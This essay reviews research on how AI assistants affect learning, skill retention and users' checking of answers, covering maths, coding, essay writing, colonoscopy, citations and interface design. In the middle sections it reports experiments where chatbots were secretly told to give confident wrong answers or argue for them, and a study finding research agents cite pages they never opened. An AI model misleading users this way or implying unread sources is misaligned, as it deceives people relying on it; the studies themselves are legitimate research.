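One of the largest experiments took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of GPT-4 with ordinary mathematics practice. GPT Base worked like the standard ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor gave hints that teachers had designed and withheld the solutions. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions. Students practised with or without AI and then took a test without it.

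An early version of the paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the later test, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm, but its users did no better on the test than students who had never had AI, so practice scores were a very poor guide to learning.

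The study's main weakness is that it tested students soon after practice, so it can't show what they remembered months later. The two versions also differed in more than their hints, because the researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions, whereas GPT Base had to work them out and often made mistakes. Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong answers, which current models would rarely give to school mathematics problems. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

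Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used a newer model that did give correct answers. In their first experiment, 354 American adults recruited online worked through twelve fraction problems, and some of these participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped more of them, compared with 74% solved by those who had worked alone.

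That comparison favored the people working alone, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, since someone who couldn't do fractions could stay in the AI group by copying. In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers therefore tested everyone on easy problems first and based the exclusions on that. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. AI still seems to have reduced what people could do alone, but by much less than the first experiment suggested. Neither experiment paid people for correct answers, and they might try harder if something were at stake.

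To compare experiments with different tests, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. The result is called *d*. In the second fractions experiment, *d* was −0.20, which is usually considered small.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a larger effect among programmers. The 52 participants used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts. According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the average scores were 50% with AI and 67%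 without, a *d* of about −0.74. At that size, the average programmer who worked without AI would outscore about three-quarters of those who had it.

The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been chance. The gap was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The two groups' scores differed most on finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. This skill could matter a great deal at work, where people increasingly have to find mistakes in code that AI has written.

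With only 26 people in each group, though, the true effect could be much smaller or larger, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. In an early pilot, 35% of participants in Shen and Tamkin's group without AI used it anyway. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Online experiments without such checks may underestimate the effects of AI because some "unaided" participants had help.

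### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) attracted far more attention than any of these studies. Fifty-four people wrote essays over three sessions while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. In a fourth session, ChatGPT users wrote without it, and people who had used no tools wrote with it.

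According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. Some of the reduced activity persisted when they later wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

Unsurprisingly, people remember less of an essay they didn't write, and their brains are less busy while a machine writes it. The fourth session is more interesting, but only 18 people took part. The ChatGPT users were also writing without help for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already practised this three times. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add concerns about the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistent reporting and whether others could reproduce the results.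 Weaker connectivity is also hard to interpret, because brain activity can fall when a task becomes easier through practice. The study gives some evidence that people engage less while ChatGPT writes for them, but very little that they became worse at writing.

### Experiments in which people learned as much or more

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which computer labs allowed AI, and staff watched to make sure students followed the rules. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so.

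The students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations) on a test without it straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), and they wrote better essays on the same topic without help. Both groups had spent about the same time on the assignment, but the AI group had spent less of it writing and more reading and searching.

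These are small gains on short tests. The first test had only five questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of a question. The students knew that their results would affect their pay, which gave them a reason to use the assistant for learning. Shen and Tamkin's programmers received a flat fee and were told to work fast. These conditions might explain much of the difference between the two experiments, but the material might too. Facts about carbon capture are easier to pick up from a good explanation than the ability to find a bug.

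In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, medical students who studied with AI remembered more than those who studied traditionally, by 1.39 standard deviations after a week and 1.01 after a month. Few changes in teaching have effects this large, and the paper suggests that the students may have paid more attention because the method was new to them. They used AI only once, so the study can't show whether the advantage would last through a whole course.

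In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI for a task did no worse when they later worked without it. Less educated participants kept a modest part of their gain, though they scored 0.2 standard deviations below more educated participants who had also used AI. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 experiment by Autor and colleagues in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts.

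*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity* (2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program and found an average gain of 0.14 standard deviations. The plausible range ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47, so the average effect could be harmful, absent or quite useful. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. One likely reason is that some studies let students use AI during the final test. Those scores measure assisted performance, so including them in the average may make AI look better for learning than it is.

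*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4, or between subjects, platforms and lengths of use. Both models are now old, however, and a current assistant can do whole assignments that GPT-4 could not.

Most of these studies lasted an hour or a few weeks. *PAUSE* describes one that covers ten years and 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered. The students were not randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, so other changes at the time could explain these results. But the study shows what students do when no researcher is watching, and suggests many of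 them use AI to avoid practising.

### How much depends on the way people use AI

In several of these experiments, people who asked for explanations did better than people who asked for answers. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems without the assistant, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write for them handed in better essays, but a week later, when they wrote without it, the advantage had disappeared.

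Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant. Programmers who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, and those who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Programmers who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Those who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result had the highest average, 86%, but only two people worked this way, too few to base a teaching method on.

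People who chose to ask for hints may also have already been more interested or able. In the fractions experiment, people who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without one. Both groups had worked through the problems unaided, so the assistant can hardly explain the gap. The non-users were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, even though the easy first test didn't show this. If so, the people who asked for hints may have had a similar advantage over those who asked for answers.

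To rule this out, researchers have to assign people to different ways of using AI. Bastani and colleagues did this by giving some classes GPT Base and others GPT Tutor. *Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did it with adults writing essays on public policy. One group was told to adopt the AI's arguments with minimal changes. A second group could use the AI only after submitting their own position and an outline, and then had to compare their points with the AI's and record at least one disagreement. A third group had no AI.

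Fifteen to twenty minutes later, everyone wrote a second essay without AI. Raters who didn't know which group each writer belonged to scored the reasoning. People who had adopted the AI's arguments scored slightly lower than those who had never used it, by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = −0.28). People who had drafted their own position first did not score lower than those who had never used it.

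This is good evidence that the way people use AI affects what they can do immediately afterwards, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. The people who drafted first also compared, revised and rewrote, and any of these steps might have been enough. The researchers also excluded 69 people from the group without AI who seemed to have used it anyway, though the result held when the analysis included everyone and estimated the missing scores. In ordinary life, few people are told to copy an AI's arguments almost unchanged, although many may do so anyway.

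The timing of AI use may also matter. Pillay describes a study by researchers in Chicago and Toronto in which participants analysed documents and built an argument. Having AI from the start helped participants who were short of time but worsened the work of those who had enough, partly because they remembered less and settled too soon on the model's framing of the question. Participants who thought for themselves before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views.

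### Endoscopists before and after AI

None of these experiments tested whether people lose a skill they have had for years. The best-known evidence that they do comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the doctors still did many procedures without it.

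In the three months before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. These doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of six percentage points in a few months would be alarming if AI had caused it.

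But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and a different mix of patients may have had fewer growths. The fall was also largest at the centres with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge these problems and adjusted for patients' age and sex, but could not adjust for everything.

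Even in the patients they examined with AI during the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3%, down from 28.4% before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI had made the doctors worse and then made up for only part of the loss. But growths may also have become rarer among the patients, or the doctors may have been more rushed, and either change would have lowered detection with or without AI.

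Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Among experienced doctors, the corresponding rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods.

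The two studies may not conflict. When the Polish doctors did the unaided procedures, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Perhaps the Polish doctors had become less watchful without losing the ability to recognise a polyp.

But the Norwegian study can't rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. At the bottom of that range, a detection rate of 28.3% would fall to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few procedures in the last period, one only 14.

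A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed doctors at one centre for three years after half of its examination rooms received an AI system. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at the start continued to improve. This study wasn't randomized either, and doctors who gain three years of experience may improve enough to hide a small loss of skill.

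### The studies side by side

The table gives the main comparison from each study. A minus sign means that people who had used AI before did worse without the tool than people who had not.

| Study | Task | Who was randomized | What was measured without the tool | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics | Nearly 1,000 students, by class | Test soon after practice | −17% with GPT Base; little change with GPT Tutor |
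| Liu, Christian and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | 667 adults | Three problems straight afterwards | 71% against 77% (*d* = −0.20) |
| Shen and Tamkin | Programming with a new library | 52 programmers | Quiz straight afterwards | 50% against 67% (*d* = −0.74) |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues | Argumentative essays | 900 adults | Second essay 15–20 minutes later | *d* = −0.28 after copying; no fall below the no-AI group after drafting first |
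| Kosmyna and colleagues | Essays | 54 people in three groups | Brain activity and essays in a fourth session | Weaker connectivity; no comparable measure of skill |
| Contractor and Reyes | Learning an unfamiliar topic | 211 undergraduates, by computer lab | Tests straight afterwards and a week later | +0.28, then +0.21 standard deviations |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Colonoscopy | Nobody, for the before-and-after comparison | Adenoma detection on days without AI | 28.4% to 22.4% |
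| Pedersen and colleagues | Colonoscopy | Nobody; each doctor went through the same periods | Polyp detection after AI was removed | No significant change |
| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* | Colonoscopy | Nobody | Adenoma detection without AI over three years | No decline |

The best-supported finding is that people often perform better while they have AI. The students in Turkey and the adults solving fractions clearly did, though METR's programmers and the experienced Norwegian doctors were among the exceptions. But better performance with AI doesn't necessarily build lasting skill. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an exoskeleton because it let consultants do technical work that they could no longer do once it was gone. The consultants' existing skills had not declined.

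There is also fairly good evidence that people learn less when they let AI do the work they are supposed to be practising. Randomized experiments have found this in mathematics, programming and essay writing, with small to moderate effects. However, Contractor and Reyes found a gain that lasted a week, and GPT Tutor did little harm, so the evidence does not show that AI generally harms learning. Nearly all the harmful effects were found in same-day tests, so it is unclear how many would last.

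Evidence that AI erodes existing skills is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, the Polish one. That result has at least two plausible explanations besides AI. The studies that found no loss are not strong enough to rule one out. Detecting polyps is also a narrow visual skill, and doctors who still do half their procedures without AI get much more practice than someone who asks an assistant about everything.

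### Abilities that nobody has tested

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that current methods can't show whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population. Companies record what people do with AI but not what they can do without it. Experiments measure unaided ability, but only in small groups and special settings. Fan proposes linking usage records, with users' consent, to independent tests of their abilities, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

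Such a study would still need to test the abilities that autonomy requires: setting one's own questions, assessing sources, noticing defeaters, and withdrawing trust and finding out some other way. The experiments so far have measured performance on fractions, quizzes, essays and polyp detection. None measured whether long-term use of assistants weakens the abilities autonomy requires. Jean could forget how to add fractions without losing much control over what she believes about her medicines.

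A few results bear indirectly on whether people who rely on AI notice errors and look for answers elsewhere. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether programmers could find errors in code, and the AI group did worst on those questions. But these programmers were new to the library, so they had failed to acquire the ability rather than lost it. Liu, Christian and colleagues measured whether people gave up when the assistant was taken away. However, the survey paid the same whether or not people skipped a fraction problem, so skipping one is weak evidence that they would fail to ring a pharmacist.

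Researchers could test these abilities more directly by randomly assigning people who rarely use assistants either to use one for all their health questions for a year or to carry on as before. At the end, they could give everyone an unfamiliar medicine, a leaflet with a warning on the back, and two websites that disagree, and see what each person asked, read and believed. They could also include a question that the assistant would never have raised. Keeping the comparison group away from AI for a year might be the hardest part, since Shen and Tamkin's first volunteers failed to avoid it for 35 minutes.

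## When people check AI answers and what makes them check better

Jean has never checked anything her assistant tells her. Nobody could check everything, though, and it would be foolish to try. If she asks what year a film came out and gets the wrong answer, she loses nothing, but a wrong answer about her medicines could put her in hospital. A check is worth making only if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

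chance of error × loss if wrong × chance that the check finds the error > cost of checking

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he can cancel a hotel booking for free. If it wrongly says yes, he will lose $500. Reading the hotel's terms would take a few minutes, which he values at $2, and he would notice a mistake 80% of the time. If the assistant gets 2% of such questions wrong, reading the terms is worth $8 to him on average (0.02 × $500 × 0.8), so he should do it. If it gets 0.2% wrong, reading them is worth only 80 cents, so he shouldn't. The break-even error rate is 0.5%.

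So as assistants improve, each user has less reason to check, and the remaining errors pass more easily:

| Assistant's error rate | Average value of a check | Does he check? | Wrong answers he believes, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8.00 | Yes | 40 |
| 0.4% | $1.60 | No | 40 |
| 0.2% | $0.80 | No | 20 |

The assistant's error rate has fallen from 2% to 0.4%, but the man believes just as many wrong answers because he has stopped reading the terms. He is still better off, since he saves $2 every time he asks. But he used to catch four in five mistakes and now catches none, so he has nothing to report that might help other users.

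The result is different for the woman with the cold. If a bad reaction would be as bad for her as losing $50,000, reading the leaflet is worth $2 of her time as long as the assistant is wrong more than once in 20,000 answers. Few users could show that their assistant is more accurate than that.

The rule is hard to apply because most people don't know how often their assistant is wrong about a given subject. They may also misjudge what a check would reveal. Asking the assistant whether it is sure takes almost no effort, but it isn't an independent check. The rule also leaves out one benefit of checking. Someone who checks now and then learns roughly how often the assistant is wrong, which helps her decide what to check in future.

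Some of an assistant's answers can also be far more likely to be wrong than others, which its overall error rate doesn't show. Suppose the assistant with a 0.2% error rate marks one answer in 20 as doubtful, and those answers contain 80% of its mistakes. Then 3.2% of the marked answers are wrong, and checking one about a $500 booking is worth $12.80. Only about 0.04% of the unmarked answers are wrong, and checking one about the same booking is worth about 17 cents. So people who use a very accurate assistant can still have good reason to check some of its answers, if they can tell which ones to doubt.

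### How readily people accept wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, as if it were one's own judgment. They gave people seven short problems that tempt most people into a particular mistake. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some problems correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, on others.

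In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46% of the problems. People with the chatbot solved 71% of the problems when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong. They opened the chat on about half the problems, and when they opened it and the advice was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. They also felt more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

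The 80% figure overstates how gullible people were. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so some participants who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Participants also had little reason to be careful, since their answers had few consequences. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is sometimes rational, because deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy.

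In a second experiment, a 30-second limit per problem lowered people's scores, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people with no limit (72% versus 75%). People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice.

In a third experiment, with 450 people, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. They also accepted right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong advice. Each participant also solved one problem without the chatbot. The paid group got this right 64% of the time, compared with 46% for problems on which the chatbot was wrong. In the unpaid group the figures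 were 42% and 31%. By this rough measure, wrong advice reduced accuracy at least as much among people who were trying harder. However, the incentive was small. Because half of the advice was wrong, even a perfect check was worth only about ten cents and a better chance in the lottery.

Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, their experiment can't show which one helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback separately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. For some participants it argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer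 after each conversation, the assistant that had argued for right answers persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had argued for wrong answers persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

These assistants were trying to mislead people, which ordinary assistants rarely do. The questions were also so hard that students in an earlier test got fewer than half right with only two options to choose from, so participants had little knowledge of their own to set against the assistant's arguments. But many people who ask about medicines are in the same position. Unless Jean checks an answer, she will probably never find out that it was wrong, and so will have no reason to change her opinion of the assistant. Jones and colleagues found that people's reliance started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In their last experiment, people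 went along with AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice became less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. The study used questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so the effect might be smaller, or do less harm, with an assistant that is usually right.

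### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Language models often contain better information about their mistakes than users can get from reading the answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using 301 people and three models that are now old. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to each possible answer. Participants read the model's answer and explanation, without seeing this probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

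Given a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, the models were more confident in the right one between 75% and 78% of the time. People were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models' explanations conveyed very little of the information in their internal probabilities about which answers were right.

People also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, so someone who knew that they usually did better could reasonably have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

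Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes. Wording helped more. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

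However, matching the wording did not help people choose more correct answers on the multiple-choice questions. They had only their own knowledge to use, and when they rejected the model's answer they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people the right answer, so it is more useful to someone who can check elsewhere, for example by calling a pharmacist.

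In some experiments, an AI's expressions of uncertainty have directly improved people's decisions. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. Either kind of warning has to be selective, because if an assistant says it is unsure about everything, its users still have to rely on its overall error rate.

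### Links that few people open

Many assistants list their sources, so opening a link ought to be one of the easiest ways to check an answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. On search pages with an AI summary, they clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They also stopped browsing altogether more often after visiting a page with a summary (26% of visits) than after visiting one without (16%).

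The summaries may not have caused these differences, and the data cannot establish causes, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same figures. Google produces summaries more often for some searches than for others. For instance, 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why" produced one, and a short answer may be all that such a search needs. By the checking rule, most trivial questions are not worth a click, so the 1% figure does not mean that people should have checked the other 99%. The figure would be more worrying if it were equally low for questions about medicines, but neither analysis reports those separately. Both analyses also cover only search summaries, and people may behave differently in conversations with assistants.

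The assistant may not have opened the pages it cites either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) examined AI systems that search the web and write reports with citations. Two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, opened between 9% and 30% of the links they cited, depending on the set of questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened fewer than 4%. All four cited mostly from search results, which may contain enough of a page to support the claim, though the researchers could not see how much text the Anthropic models received. Still, a user who takes a citation as a sign that the assistant has read the whole page will often be mistaken.

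Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that citations are not enough for another reason. Users also need to be able to see whether a source supports the particular claim, find out why the system chose it, and challenge the answer if it doesn't hold up. A link to a forty-page document about a drug fails this test for most people, because finding the relevant sentence could take half an hour. In terms of the checking rule, the link hardly reduces the effort of checking. A link that opened at the sentence about cold remedies, with the surrounding sentences visible, would reduce it a great deal.

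Karnatak and colleagues also hold that reliance is warranted only if the system communicates its limits and treats users as people whose own knowledge counts. These are good requirements for a system that advises doctors or lawyers, but they may not all be necessary for warranted reliance. A doctor with excellent evidence that a system is right about a certain drug seems to have good grounds for relying on it, even if its answers are dismissive and never mention its limits. She would be more likely to be misled about a drug on which the system has less information.

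### Warnings, explanations and training

Many chat windows carry a warning that the assistant can make mistakes. This is the easiest remedy for a company to provide, but it seems to be one of the least effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle AI errors. In one, medical students who saw ChatGPT's usual warning took its diagnostic advice just as readily as students who saw none. In another, a countermeasure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

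Blanchard and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing between doubting an answer, checking it, and acting on it, which experiments often fail to separate. A person can doubt an answer and not check it, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the experiments measured what people finally did, but few measured whether they had doubted or checked the answer first. So when a remedy fails, it is often unclear whether people never doubted the answer or doubted it but couldn't find out more.

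General warnings probably fail because they apply to every answer, so they don't help people choose which ones to check. More specific information works better. In experiments on three kinds of task, Ángel Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately. A notice that an assistant often confuses drugs with similar names would help in the same way, but someone would first have to discover the problem.

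According to Blanchard and colleagues, people who received explanations relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and asked fewer follow-up questions. Sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. This is probably because sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. This may not apply when an explanation includes a step users can check themselves, such as a claim about the ingredients on a packet.

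Training can backfire too. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of those working without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had GPT-4 and training in how to use it. Perhaps the training made them more confident in the tool without helping them see where it would fail.

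People's own reports are a poor guide to which designs work. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people choosing a car found AI search more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions. A company that asked users which design they preferred could therefore pick the one that misleads them more.

Companies may also get less protection from warnings than they hope. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also penalised lawyers for submitting citations that an AI invented. So it seems courts and tribunals expect professionals to check AI answers, but not always customers.

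### Making people answer first

Some designs force people to think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked people to make meals healthier using a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Depending on the design, people had to commit to their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who probably needed it least.

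Answering before seeing the AI's answer does not always make people more accurate. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their own diagnosis first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's diagnosis first. If the AI is better than the user, a user who has committed to an answer may be too slow to give it up.

However, the practice also helps the user choose which answers to check, without extra work. In the earlier worked example of a user and an assistant answering the same questions, the assistant was wrong in about 5% of the cases where they agreed and 21% of the cases where they disagreed. Someone who writes down her own guess before asking can therefore check only the answers that differ from it, where mistakes are more than four times as common. This doesn't work if she has no opinion to begin with, or if she reveals her guess to a sycophantic assistant.

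### Designing for failures that seldom happen

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that AI systems mostly lack recognizable signs of failure, so users can't tell when to stop relying on them and start thinking. By contrast, a broken shovel looks and feels wrong, radiologists learn the signs that a patient has moved during a scan, and pilots learn what each warning light means. Buijsman and colleagues see the lack of such signs in AI as a loss of autonomy as well as accuracy, because people who can't tell when a tool is failing also can't tell whether their decisions serve their own aims.

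Their first proposal is to build defeaters into the system. Software could warn a doctor when a patient is very unlike those in the system's training data, since AI tends to be less reliable for such patients. It could also point out facts that the system ignores. For example, NarxCare, a program that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted, goes through the patient's past medicine purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A note that a vet had prescribed some of these drugs would give the doctor a reason to doubt a high score.

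A second proposal is to stop relying on people to catch the AI's mistakes. Buijsman and colleagues note that people find it hard to stay attentive when failures are rare, and that drivers who trust a self-driving system more take longer to react. So as a system improves, the checking rule gives its users less reason to check, and they also find it harder to concentrate when they do. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners watch to counter lapses of attention, but an assistant that planted false answers about medicines would mislead anyone who missed them.

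It may be better to have the person and the AI work separately. Buijsman and colleagues cite a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and one AI system, instead of the usual two radiologists, independently examined each set of images. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient went for further tests. This arrangement saved work and improved detection, and the radiologist kept practising the whole task. Similarly, a driver-assistance system can nudge the steering wheel while the driver continues to steer, and experiments with such systems have not found that they slow drivers' reactions.

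This is harder to arrange for someone asking a question at home. Jean can't assess her medicines independently, because she lacks the knowledge she asked the assistant for. The closest equivalent might be a second system that looks up her medicines in a database without seeing the assistant's answer, and alerts her if the results conflict.

Where separate roles are impossible, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, as pilots have in simulators, and "positive friction", meaning small obstacles that make people stop and reflect. They think some lost skills, such as mental arithmetic, usually don't need protecting. They acknowledge that we have little evidence yet on whether built-in defeaters, training for AI users or friction will work as intended. General warnings have had weak results, and a defeater that appears too often would become another warning that people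 ignore.

### What developers say they aim for

Developers have begun to state what they want their assistants to do for users' thinking. A Google research paper by Marchal and colleagues, which is not a policy for the company's products, proposes that AI agents should support a person's reasoning instead of replacing it. For example, before offering to turn a user's notes into an essay, the assistant might ask what she thinks of their structure, if she wants to be asked. It should also be able to say what evidence supports an answer and under what conditions the answer would no longer hold. Knowing those conditions would have helped Jean two years later, when her dose had changed. Interfaces could also distinguish claims based on scientific consensus from those that come from a few blogs.

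Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that these aims conflict with others. Users may find an extra perspective pedantic or irrelevant, so an assistant that encourages critical thought may satisfy them less. Detailed reasoning takes effort to read, and people may ignore it or trust the answer more just because it is there. If someone wants to explore the idea that the Earth is flat, an assistant that simply satisfies their curiosity may help spread a false belief. Marchal and colleagues suggest that the assistant should add context by default while leaving the user in control.

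Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to set out how the company wants Claude to behave, says Claude should protect users' epistemic autonomy by offering balanced perspectives, being wary of promoting its own views, and encouraging independent thinking. It accepts some reliance. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and people can reasonably depend on a doctor or an encyclopedia they cannot check, as long as the source is reliable and their trust responds to that reliability.

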